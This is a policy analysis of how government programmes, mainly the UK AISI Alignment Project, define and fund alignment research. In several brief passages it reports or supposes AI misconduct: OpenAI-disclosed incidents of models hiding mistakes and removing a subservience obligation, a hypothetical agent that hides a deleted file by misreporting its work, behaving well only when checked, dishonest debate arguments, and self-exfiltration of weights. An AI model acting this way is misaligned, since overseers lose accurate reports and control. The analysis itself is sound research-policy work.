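# Alignment as a named category in government research funding

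## What it means for a government to fund alignment research by name

AI alignment is research on building AI systems that do what people intend and do not attempt harmful actions. AI companies and charities have funded it for years, and governments started more recently. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened a fund called the Alignment Project. Other public programmes fund similar research under different names, and the word "alignment" has several meanings.

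The choice of word matters because officials write down what they will fund, researchers write proposals to match, and reviewers compare the two. A loose or ambiguous word in the officials' description can in principle send money to the wrong projects. Whether it does depends on how the funder defines the word, who applies the definition, and what happens when priorities change.

### Alignment and the terms around it

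A misaligned system can be fully competent. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes models hiding mistakes and breaking rules. One agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

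Suppose a coding agent accidentally deletes a file, notices, and hides the mistake by reporting that the job went to plan. It had the skill to do the work and the information to report honestly, but its behaviour served another goal, perhaps looking successful, that its developers never meant to teach it.

In this example, alignment research tries to produce an agent that admits the deletion. AI control research tries to prevent harm from an AI system even if it attempts harmful actions. A control researcher assumes that the agent might lie and limits the damage, for instance by keeping backups out of its reach. Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside an AI model, and might look for signs in the model's internal activity that it registered the deletion it left out of its report. Robustness is how reliably a system behaves under unusual or hostile inputs. An agent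 that usually admits its mistakes might hide them when a malicious web page instructs it to. Assurance is evidence, such as a mathematical proof or a test, that a system meets a stated requirement, such as logging every file deletion.

AI safety is the wider field of reducing harm from AI, and it includes alignment and control. It also includes work that has little to do with what a system aims to do. For example, the first chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers risk assessment, including AI's effects on the world after release. The report then covers specifying, building and verifying systems.

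"Alignment" and "control" name a goal. "Interpretability" names a kind of knowledge, "robustness" a property and "assurance" a kind of evidence, and each can serve that goal or a different one. *AI Forge* (2026), a list of research challenges from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), presents interpretability tools mainly as a way for operators to audit a model, and secondarily as a way to extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, wants proofs that AI-written software is correct. Those proofs would be useful even if every AI system were perfectly aligned, because an aligned system can still write bugs. Whether a project on interpretability or assurance is alignment research therefore depends on its purpose.

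Funders define alignment differently, and a single funder may use several wordings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the press release for the Alignment Project, describes alignment as making AI "behave as designed", as making it act in our interests, and as making it behave as we want. A partner quoted in the release refers to human values. These aims can easily conflict. A video app that keeps teenagers awake until three in the morning may be behaving as designed but against their interests. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment more carefully, as making AI that does what people intend, causes no damage along the way, and stays "under human oversight and control". That last phrase includes at least some control research in alignment, whereas the fund's eligibility rule lists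 "alignment and control" as a pair.

### How public research money reaches researchers

Governments have four main ways to pay for research, and they differ in who writes the scope (the statement of what work is eligible) and who judges whether a proposal fits it.

The Alignment Project was an open call, in which the funder publishes a scope and a deadline and takes proposals from anyone who meets the rules. Researchers first submitted a short expression of interest, and UK AISI invited promising applicants to submit a full proposal. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* advised researchers who were unsure whether they were in scope to apply anyway and let AISI, which had published the scope, decide. At the second stage, a panel reviewed the proposals independently of the research sponsors who had helped applicants improve them. Each of the fund's partners could also score applications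 by its own criteria.

UK AISI has also run a smaller open call, the Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It asked for research that would not happen without the money. This requirement, called additionality, is separate from scope, because a project can clearly be alignment research and still be one the applicant would have done anyway.

A directed programme starts from one person's plan. At ARIA, a Programme Director writes a programme thesis, a public statement of the technical bet behind the programme, and then pays teams to build the parts. In its 2024 call for the Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA told applicants that those on the shortlist would meet the director before the final selection, so the person who sets the scope is also closely involved in judging applications. An advantage of a thesis many pages long is that the scope depends less on the meaning of any single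 word. But the scope can also change when the director's view of the technology does, and ARIA published a substantially different thesis for Safeguarded AI in May 2026.

American agencies have traditionally split along similar lines. According to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, a single programme manager typically sets a DARPA programme's technical objectives in advance, while the National Science Foundation (NSF) typically issues a solicitation and then holds a merit review. AI Forge, which the two agencies developed together, combines these approaches. Its challenge list came out of a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. University teams then submit abstracts, and a Governing Council invites some of them to pitch and picks the winners, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The companies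 whose models the research concerns therefore helped set its scope.

With a prize, the funder describes a result and pays whoever achieves it, so judges compare finished work with a target and nobody has to decide beforehand whether a proposal counts as alignment. The closest thing to a prize among the main cases is a hackathon that the White House proposed in 2025, where academics would test AI systems for transparency, security flaws and similar issues. Prizes suit problems where success can be checked. In much of alignment it can't be, because there is no agreed test of whether a model that behaves well under observation would also behave well unobserved.

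Finally, a government can employ the researchers itself. UK AISI, a directorate of its department, does its own research and has over 100 technical staff, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Managers choose the topics, so there are no eligibility rules for outsiders to misread. In-house work is probably the hardest kind to count, though, because salaries are rarely tied to a research topic the way grants are.

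### What a named category does

When a government names alignment in a funding programme, it signals that the subject is a priority. In its press release, the UK government called alignment one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, published by the AI news site Transformer, treated the launch as a further endorsement of the problem's legitimacy. That endorsement may matter as much as the money to a mathematician or an economist who is unsure whether the subject is respectable.

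The name also sets eligibility, so an excellent scientific proposal can go unfunded if it isn't relevant to alignment. The Alignment Project funds research that "contributes to AI alignment and control", and relevance is the first of five criteria for an expression of interest, ahead of feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the quality of the team. Applicants have to say which of AISI's research priorities their proposal mostly addresses.

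Naming alignment may also attract applicants. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, after saying that people just beginning to explore the subject were welcome. The fund also offered grants of up to £1 million, free computing and help from AISI's researchers, and would have drawn many applicants under a less appealing name. It is hard to know how much the name added, because nobody compared the fund with a similar one under another name.

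Last, naming the category lets a government report how much it spends on alignment. AISI could announce £27 million for alignment research, and outsiders could compare that figure with others. When the fund stood at £15 million, Transformer compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, and with the £59 million behind Safeguarded AI. Such comparisons are useful but can mislead. The £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, so it overstates what governments spent, and the £59 million is comparable only if one counts mathematical assurance as alignment.

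### How a label can fail

One kind of failure occurs when "alignment" means something else in another field. For example, a genetics group might apply to an alignment fund with a proposal called "Scalable AI Alignment for Whole Genomes". Biologists have long used "alignment" for lining up DNA sequences to compare them, and the group wants to do this with a neural network. Any reviewer would quickly catch the mistake, but a keyword search of a grants database would not, so this kind of obvious mismatch is a bigger problem for people who count alignment spending than for people who award the grants.

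Some other uses of "alignment" are closer to the subject and harder to tell apart from it. Under the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as copied in the policy archive AGORA, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) is to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". This is research on how AI models behave, and it uses the word correctly, but it concerns whose opinions a model repeats. The Alignment Project's own guidance uses the word in its ordinary office sense when it requires proposals to "align with the objectives" of the fund.

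A different problem is vagueness, where everyone means roughly the same thing by "alignment" but almost any project fits. Suppose a software firm asks for £300,000 to reduce the number of wrong answers its customer-service chatbot gives about refunds. Customers want correct answers, so the project would make an AI system behave as we want it to, which is enough to qualify under the loosest wording in the UK press release. It would very likely fail under the actual scope in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, which covers projects that help to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, or to design systems that do not attempt them. A minister's phrase can be looser than the eligibility text, so criticism based only on a programme's announcement may miss what the programme actually funds. Where the scope itself is vague, reviewers have to define it one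 proposal at a time, and the chatbot firm, which had strong commercial reasons to fix the problem anyway, competes with people who have no other source of money.

A scope can also be too narrow. Under a call restricted to new methods for training language models to follow instructions, an economist could not get funding for a mathematical study of how a supervisor can get truthful reports from a system that knows more than the supervisor does. The study would address the general form of the deleted file problem, but it would be ineligible because it would not involve training any models. AISI tried to guard against this by inviting projects that address its two questions even if they don't match any problem on its list. Narrowness is the hardest of these failures to detect from outside, because a list of grants includes misjudged awards but not researchers who read the call and decided not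 to apply. The obvious remedy is to loosen the wording, but that would make projects like the refund chatbot eligible again.

Conversely, a government can fund relevant work under another name. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is closer to what is usually called alignment. One of its challenges under that heading is to make models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. The label does not hurt a team that wins a grant for this work, but researchers who search for alignment funding can miss the call, and anyone who adds up public spending by label will get too small a number.

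### The three main cases

The American entry below, AI Forge, began as a recommendation in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, under a heading on interpretability, control and robustness. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, pointed out that the plan's key measures were only proposals. AI Forge followed about ten months later. For Safeguarded AI, the funding figure comes from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* and the dates come from Ammann's revised thesis, in *Safeguarded AI*.

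| Programme | Funder | Date | Sum | Label in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI, with public, corporate and charitable partners | Launched 30 July 2025 | Over £15m at launch, later £27m | "AI alignment"; "alignment and control" in the eligibility rule |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | First thesis early 2024; revised thesis May 2026 | £59m | "Safeguarded AI"; "mathematical assurance" and "formal verification" for the work itself |
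| Action Plan research, now AI Forge | DARPA and NSF, working with US CAISI | Plan July 2025; AI Forge announced 1 June 2026 | No sum with the recommendation; cap of $1.5m per project in AI Forge's first cycle | "AI interpretability, AI control, and adversarial robustness" |

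## How the UK Alignment Project defined eligible work

UK AISI defined the scope of the Alignment Project in three texts: an application guidance document, a research agenda on the fund's website, and a set of answers to applicants' questions. Applicants could read all three before the deadline of 10 September 2025. The definitions of eligible work are mostly consistent but differ slightly, and the one in the answers is the loosest.

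### The two scope questions

In its guidance, UK AISI said the project's purpose was to fund "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned systems". It then asked how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt to, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

Only the question about design concerns alignment in the narrow sense, which is about what a system tries to do. The question about prevention concerns control, which limits the damage whatever a system attempts. Similarly, a bank wants to hire cashiers who don't steal, and it wants its money to be safe if it hires a thief. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, since keeping a thief away from the safe doesn't make him honest.

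AISI's staff knew that the fund's name covered only half of its scope. When they posted the agenda on a forum for AI researchers, they headed the two questions "AI Control" and "AI Alignment". Others involved used "alignment" more loosely. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who advises the fund, describes the general goal of alignment on UK AISI's website as "preventing AI systems from carrying out actions" that put collective security at risk, which is almost exactly the control question.

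Some of the wording affects who could apply. AISI did not define "collective security", but the phrase seems to exclude harm to a single customer and include, for example, an agent that sabotages a power grid. The words "even when" make the control question broader than control research. Read literally, it also covers a system that blacks out a city through an ordinary bug, or one that obediently helps a terrorist. Only the phrase "misaligned systems" in the stated purpose excludes these cases.

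The guidance and the agenda also differ on whether the two questions are a complete list. In the guidance, priority questions "include" these two, so there could be others. In the agenda, UK AISI wrote that in-scope projects "will aim to address either" of them, which rules out other questions but leaves open the list of problems under each. The eligibility rule refers applicants to the agenda for the full scope, so the stricter version should apply. But the relevance criterion is looser, because UK AISI "particularly" welcomed proposals that match the research priorities, which implies that others could succeed. Applicants could show their contribution by advancing those priorities, filling gaps in existing knowledge, or giving policymakers useful insights. Almost any competent proposal fills a gap in knowledge, so the only firm requirement left is that the research fit the fund's objectives.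 UK AISI used the same two questions and eligibility rule in the first version of the guidance.

### How the wording varied

Descriptions of the fund differed depending on whether researchers found it through a press release, a grants website or a colleague. The government's grant listing had two on the same page. UK AISI first set out the scope questions, then further down defined alignment as developing systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours", with no mention of collective security.

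The narrowest definition came from AISI's alignment team. Its research plan, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, published earlier in 2025, limited the team's work to AI systems that act on their own, outside human control, in ways that could do extreme harm. The table compares this definition with the fund's texts.

| Text | Aim | What it would include | What it would exclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
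| UK government press release, July 2025 | AI that acts in our interests, follows our goals as it grows more capable, and responds to oversight | Alignment, control, safeguards against misuse, most work on reliability | Very little |
| UK AISI guidance, July 2025 | Mitigations for risks from misaligned systems | Alignment and control | Misuse of obedient systems; studies of a threat that offer no mitigation |
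| UK AISI research agenda | Progress on either scope question | Alignment and control, including theory far from any product | Good AI research that bears on neither question |
| UK AISI blog post, February 2026 | AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under oversight | Alignment, control, accidents, small harms, rules for deployed systems | Research on AI's wider social effects |
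| *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* | Less risk from autonomous systems outside human control | Alignment and some control | Privacy, minor harms, most misuse |

Misuse shows most clearly how these wordings differ. If a fraudster asks a model to write convincing letters that appear to come from a bank and the model does so, it has done what its user intended. A safeguard against this would count as alignment work under the July press release, because fraud is not in our interests. By February 2026 the UK government had a shorter definition. Its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended". Under that definition, whether the safeguard counts depends on whether the fraudster's or the developer's intentions matter.

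The February texts were published at the same time as the awards, so they could not have misled first-round applicants. They matter more for how outsiders understand the funding.

### The research agenda

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* is much more specific than any of these definitions. It has eleven areas, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training methods, and AI control. UK AISI advised readers to go straight to their own field, which explains why most of the headings name academic disciplines rather than risks.

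Hilton (2025) wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that AISI had deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community underrates, rather than trying to cover the whole subject. This partly explains why the list surprised people who already knew the field. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as "surprisingly theoretical / broad". AISI also warned that some entries are longer simply because its own staff and collaborators had worked on those areas.

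The UK Alignment Project wants complexity theorists, many of whom would work on a problem described in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). As AI systems take on tasks that people struggle to check, human approval stops being good evidence that the work is correct, so training on approval is no longer enough. Developers can either train a system on easier tasks and hope that its good behaviour carries over to harder ones (generalisation), or find ways for people to judge the hard tasks (scalable oversight).

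Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a system learns from its training, and it bears mostly on generalisation. Training examples fix a model's behaviour only on the inputs they contain. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to report the files it deletes, and every training example comes from a setting where someone checks the logs. An agent that always reports deletions would score perfectly, but so would one that reports them only when it expects a check. Which one the developer gets depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* includes questions such as when a network that seems aligned in training stops being so in new situations, and whether researchers can put an upper limit on how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints during further training.

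The same area also includes questions that any AI company would like answered, such as why certain learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts a model) work better than others, and how a model stays accurate when engineers store its numbers less precisely. UK AISI included them on the grounds that nobody can steer training without understanding it, and that gaps in the theory could hide something important. This is plausible, but it would justify nearly all theoretical research on deep learning, and some of the results would advance capabilities faster than alignment.

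Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, is relevant to scalable oversight. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a weak judge can pick the honest side of an argument they could not have worked out alone. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* describes an obstacle called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw hidden somewhere in it. The effort of building the argument grows at a moderate, polynomial rate with its length, but the effort an honest opponent needs to refute it can grow exponentially, for instance by doubling with each added step.

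A newer version, prover-estimator debate, is meant to avoid this. One system breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* listed ten open problems about debate for applicants, most of them on this protocol. One problem, which someone could work on without training a language model, is to prove a similar result without needing the estimator to have more computing power than the prover.

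Even a successful proof would leave a safety gap. Such proofs typically guarantee good behaviour in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate. With ε at 0.001, a system that gives a million answers would get about a thousand wrong. If the errors are random, most will be on things that hardly matter. The alignment team worries that an advanced system might be able to choose which cases it gets wrong.

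Economists already have theories about a principal who employs an agent with different aims and better information. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* gives an example of how AI changes them. An existing theorem shows that simple linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the output, are best when the principal doesn't know everything the agent could do. But the theorem assumes that the agent can't badly hurt the principal, for example through sabotage, and this can't be assumed of an advanced AI system. Cognitive scientists can also contribute, because human ratings shape how models behave and raters make systematic mistakes. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* includes the question of whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve alignment. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, a group of AISI staff and university researchers, later addressed the discipline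 directly in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*.

The more empirical areas are closer to what AI companies do. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* covers turning abstract worries into tests, for example of models that might try to deceive the tester. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* covers adjusting a model after its main training.

Control has its own area at the end of the list, but it also appears under economics, cognitive science and post-training. A count of control projects based on the main area applicants chose will therefore probably be too low.

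### What the clarifications added

AISI published answers to applicants' questions on launch day, 30 July 2025, and added answers from a webinar on 13 August. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) includes a question about whether applications must be technical or can come from international relations, governance and policy studies. AISI welcomed non-technical work that fits the fund's priorities and passes the selection criteria. On paper, this allows a wider range of methods but keeps the subject the same.

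The answers about security and privacy extend eligibility beyond alignment. AISI accepted work on software and hardware security, and on data privacy, "if linked to AI safety and security risks". The guidance has nearly the same phrase but requires the risks to come "from misaligned systems". Without that requirement, a project could qualify by addressing risks that don't involve a misaligned system. AISI's staff work on many such risks, and its list of research areas includes criminal misuse, AI's effects on the economy and society, and the use of AI to manipulate people.

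The webinar answers also defined eligible work broadly. Projects on vision models were admissible if they were relevant to AI safety. Projects on new threats were admissible on the same condition, although the guidance had asked for mitigations. One participant said the two scope questions were much broader than the listed areas and asked whether UK AISI would fund only those areas. UK AISI replied that it sought a fit with its priorities but was "open to innovative topics relevant to AI safety". The test had therefore widened since the guidance, from alignment and control to AI safety, the field that contains both.

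A few one-line answers are limited evidence of what AISI considered eligible, because it told applicants to read the guidance first and every proposal still had to pass the relevance criterion. Some of the looseness may also be accidental. The first version of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* included an entry on whether unsuccessful applicants to AISI's earlier schemes, including the Challenge Fund, could reuse their applications "for the Challenge Fund". This made little sense in a document about a different fund, and AISI corrected it two weeks later. Most likely, someone adapted the Challenge Fund's answers, and the generous replies on privacy and hardware could have come from there too. Applicants had no way of knowing this and would have taken the answers at face value.

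### Four borderline proposals

The differences are easier to see with specific projects. All four of these are invented.

If a group of physicists applied for £400,000 to explain why some learning-rate schedules produce better models than others, their project would be in scope because the topic is on UK AISI's list almost word for word. This would be true even if they never mentioned harmful behaviour and the main beneficiaries were companies that want cheaper training. To count as alignment in the narrow sense, the project would need a further step, such as showing that the schedule affects whether a model learns to deceive. UK AISI suggests this kind of link but does not require it.

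Next, some engineers propose a chip that protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If they want to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights, no AI system is misbehaving and the project addresses neither scope question. If they want to stop the model from copying itself to an outside server, the project counts as control. The chip might be identical in both cases. Either version would be eligible under the clarification on hardware security, so the engineers would not need to decide which threat the chip was meant to address.

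A project to stop a hospital's chatbot from revealing one patient's records to another would look ineligible under the two questions, because the chatbot isn't attempting anything and the harm falls on individuals. Under the answer on privacy it is probably eligible, since leaking medical records is a security risk in the ordinary sense. AISI's learning theory questions also mention leaks of private information as one way in which good behaviour in training can break down later. The project would be much closer to alignment if the team studied why a model that kept information private in training stopped doing so in use, and treated the hospital as a test case.

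Finally, political scientists want to study how aviation regulators get airlines to report near misses, and to design a similar scheme for reporting AI agents that deceive their operators. The study concerns misaligned systems, and early reports might prevent later harm. But none of the eleven areas covers law or politics, and the study would not change what any system attempts. The team can apply under AISI's answer on non-technical work, but the published texts don't settle whether the study fits the fund's priorities.

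None of the four, as first described, is clearly alignment research in the narrow sense, but one could reasonably argue that each is eligible under at least one of AISI's texts.

### AISI's other grant schemes

AISI had two earlier schemes for some of this work. The first, the Systemic Safety grants, aimed to make society more resilient to AI. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024) suggests topics such as how insurers should price AI risks and what new infrastructure AI agents might need. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the scheme drew more than 300 applications. Over 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, and 20 projects won grants of up to £200,000. The winners studied topics including disinformation during security incidents, AI in high-hazard workplaces, and the privacy risks of smart wearables. One theme, on decision theory, mentions "more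 aligned choices", but few of the 20 projects would fit either of the Alignment Project's questions.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists its four categories as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* describes alignment as the match between an AI's goals and actions and human intentions, and control as the design and evaluation of control protocols. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise called alignment and human oversight two separate open questions. Like the Alignment Project, the fund was also open to work outside its named categories, and UK AISI's *Grants* invites proposals on other innovative topics relevant to safe and secure AI.

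In March 2025, alignment and control were two of four separate categories. In July, a fund named after alignment covered both, though AISI may just have wanted a short name. By February 2026, AISI's definition of alignment included human oversight and control. The word therefore covered more in 2026 than it had a year earlier, which matters when comparing the schemes.

When asked, UK AISI said that applicants it had turned down for the Systemic Safety grants or the Challenge Fund could reuse their applications for the Alignment Project, and it encouraged them to pursue their research there. This was sensible advice for a team whose proposal had been rejected in the Challenge Fund's alignment category, particularly as the new fund offered up to five times as much money. But the Systemic Safety scheme had turned down roughly 280 proposals, most of them presumably about society's resilience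 to AI. A proposal on insurance pricing, for example, could become eligible for the Alignment Project only if the applicants changed the research or how they described it, or relied on the looser answers.

### How broad the scope should be

The best argument for a broad scope is that alignment needs people who have never worked on it. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* argues that many of the gaps in current methods can become well-defined problems in existing fields, which specialists can solve without understanding all of alignment. The team thought there were already enough such problems to occupy ten times as many theorists. A scope written in the vocabulary of AI safety would put many of these specialists off.

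Defining eligible work broadly is also a hedge, because much of the agenda depends on debate, which may not work. One reader who commented on the team's plan expected it to fail but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. UK AISI also includes entirely new approaches in its section on complexity theory, because it is very uncertain whether existing ones will succeed. A broad rule also keeps good proposals that a strict one would deter, and it adds little work at the first stage, where a reviewer can reject an irrelevant 500-word statement in minutes.

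However, the fund was small. It launched with £15 million, enough for only 15 projects at the usual maximum of £1 million. Privacy and hardware security have other sources of research money, and AISI had already created schemes for misuse and resilience. Each grant for work in these areas leaves less for problems that few others will fund. A loose definition also leaves applicants to guess which work reviewers will consider eligible.

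On balance, the case for breadth is convincing for disciplines but much weaker for topics. The alignment team argues that a complexity theorist should be able to apply with a complexity theory problem, provided that solving it would help with alignment. That requires accepting any field and any method, which the agenda already does, but not funding privacy research unrelated to what an AI system is trying to do. AISI could have kept nearly all the benefits of its open invitation if its answers on privacy and hardware had required applicants to explain how their work would change what a system attempts, or what happens if it attempts something harmful.

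## How 800 applications became 60 grants

UK AISI defined its scope loosely, so reviewers did much of the sorting. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and 60 won funding. AISI rejected most of the others after reading a short form.

### The expression of interest

Suppose a complexity theorist wants money to prove a result about debate between AI systems. On the first form, which doesn't cover the research, the theorist confirms that the university counts as an academic institution, that they have the authority to apply, that they will supply whatever UK AISI and its partners need for background checks, and that AISI may process their data. AISI then checks the university's registration and finances. It also required lead applicants to have an employment contract with their institution for the length of the grant, which ruled out most PhD students.

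Next, the theorist fills in an expression of interest, listing five earlier pieces of work and describing the project in a problem statement of at most 500 words. In its guidance, UK AISI suggested covering what the problem is, why it matters to the fund's priorities, how the applicant would solve it and what would be new. Split evenly, that is about 125 words for each, which leaves little room to explain why a theorem about computation would make AI systems safer. The form allows another 500 words for deliverables and 200 for the budget.

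AISI's research sponsors, the experts who later help shortlisted applicants, read these forms and judged their quality. The published timetable allowed a week between the September deadline and the first results, but AISI set it before knowing how many people would apply and may have taken longer. If AISI kept to it, the sponsors had five working days to read up to 960,000 words. In a team of twenty, each person would have had to read eight applications a day.

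### The five criteria

Sponsors judged each expression of interest on five criteria. The right-hand column gives invented reasons why the debate proposal might fail.

| Criterion | What AISI asked for | How the theorist could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's objectives | The proof has no clear link to misaligned AI |
| Feasibility | Clear aims and methods, realistic for the time and budget | Nobody can promise a proof within a year |
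| Innovation | Something new, beyond an incremental improvement | The result slightly tightens a known bound |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to their use | Only other theorists would read the paper |
| Team and resources | Expertise, a track record and a justified budget | The theorist has never worked on AI |

UK AISI told applicants that applications had to pass all five criteria. But when someone at the webinar asked which criterion counted most, AISI replied that it would judge expressions of interest "holistically". Both can be true if reviewers set a fairly low bar on each criterion and then use their overall impression to compare the applications that pass.

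Requiring proposals to pass every criterion disadvantages those that are excellent in one respect and weak in another. It also makes mistaken rejections more likely. If a reviewer judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a proposal that deserves to pass all five criteria will do so only 77% of the time.

For one part of Safeguarded AI, ARIA took nearly the opposite approach. It expected proposals to "spike", or be strong on some criteria and weaker on others. Reviewers scored each criterion and the proposal as a whole, and the final score was an overall view, not a sum or an average. No technical reviewer could advance or reject a proposal alone.

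ARIA's approach is probably better at finding unusual projects. But a fund named after alignment has good reason to make relevance a strict requirement, because otherwise a brilliant proposal on another subject could win on its other merits. The case for strictly requiring actionability is weaker, because a theorist often can't say in advance who will use a proof.

### From shortlist to award

AISI matched each shortlisted applicant with a sponsor based on the proposal's subject. Under the guidance, they had four weeks to revise it together, though AISI told applicants that three was typical. The sponsor could help the applicant narrow the question, comment on methods and risks, and match the budget to the work, then checked that the application met the fund's standards. Applicants rejected at the first stage got no individual feedback but could revise their proposals for a later round.

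The theorist then submitted a full proposal and a detailed budget. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the proposals, because UK AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency to favour a proposal one has helped to write. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board decided which proposals to fund. When it announced the awards, AISI described the final assessors as expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which suggests that someone also checked whether reviewers were scoring consistently.

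The fund's partners could apply their own criteria, so a proposal that satisfied AISI could still fail to interest a particular funder. The difference was largest for companies. AISI told them they might receive investment instead of a grant, in return for a stake in the business. An investor would presumably want to know whether the company could make money, which is not among the five criteria.

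### Where the cuts fell

AISI's earlier Systemic Safety grants had a similar overall success rate, but their applicant pool shrank mostly at a different stage. Both application totals are minimums, so the true first-stage and overall rates are slightly lower than these figures.

| | Alignment Project | Systemic Safety grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 (13% of applications) | 82 (27% of applications) |
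| Funded | 60 (59% of the shortlist) | 20 (24% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | 7.5% | 7% |

The Alignment Project rejected seven in eight applicants at the first stage, which accounted for about 94% of all rejections. Applicants who passed that stage had a better than even chance of a grant.

The two schemes also gave AISI's staff different roles. For the Systemic Safety grants, two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, ran the assessment. Outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, a panel chaired by Siân John of the security company NCC Group assessed it, and AISI made the final choice. For the Alignment Project, AISI's experts read the applications first and independent assessors came in afterwards. This gave AISI less say over which shortlisted projects won, but much more over which projects the independent assessors saw.

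The 59% rate is hard to interpret. The sponsors may have chosen well, their help may have turned middling proposals into good ones, or the panel may have been lenient. The fund also grew between the launch and the awards, which may have let AISI support proposals it would otherwise have rejected. AISI had also said it would shortlist applications by their likelihood of winning, so it presumably wanted a high rate.

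### How a sift goes wrong

A vague call can make selection less accurate even if the reviewers are just as good as before. The following numbers are invented to show how, and are not estimates for the Alignment Project.

Each call attracts 800 applications. Reviewers accept 80% of the proposals that would contribute to alignment and 10% of those that would not.

| | Clear call | Vague call |
| --- | --- | --- |
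| On-target applications | 200 | 80 |
| Off-target applications | 600 | 720 |
| On-target proposals accepted | 160 | 64 |
| Off-target proposals accepted | 60 | 72 |
| On-target share of those accepted | 73% | 47% |

With the vague call, more than half of the accepted proposals are off target, even though the reviewers make mistakes at the same rates. The same problem arises in screening for a rare disease, where even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms because hardly anyone tested is ill.

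A vague call can lower the share of accepted proposals that are on target even if it puts off no good applicants. If 200 people with on-target proposals still apply, but off-target applications triple from 600 to 1,800, that share again falls to 47%. Vagueness will probably also make reviewers less accurate, since they have less to compare a proposal with. If they accept 20% of the off-target proposals instead of 10%, the share falls further, to 31%.

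The same arithmetic supports some broad calls. Suppose AISI's invitation to economists and mathematicians adds 100 on-target applications and 300 off-target ones to the clear call. The on-target share stays at 73%, while the number of on-target proposals accepted rises from 160 to 240. The effect of a broader call therefore depends on whether the applicants it attracts are more or less likely to submit on-target proposals than those who would have applied anyway. This is another reason for a call to welcome many disciplines while limiting topics more strictly.

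If a second, independent panel with the same error rates reviews the 136 proposals accepted under the vague call, it will accept about 51 on-target proposals and 7 off-target ones, raising the on-target share to 88%. Together, the two rounds will have rejected 29 of the original 80 on-target proposals. But the panel's errors are unlikely to be independent of the first reviewers' errors. When one expert wrongly accepts a proposal, another is more likely than average to make the same mistake, particularly after four weeks of expert help with the writing. If the panel accepts 40% of the remaining off-target proposals, the on-target share is only 64%.

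Real reviewers may well do worse than the ones in this example. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) examined 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. The average rank correlation between two reviewers of the same applications was only 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two such reviewers would agree on which of two proposals is better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Members of funding panels agreed more, with a correlation of 0.38. However, those scores are for overall merit, and reviewers can probably agree more easily on whether a project is about alignment than on whether it is good.

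### What expert sponsors add and risk

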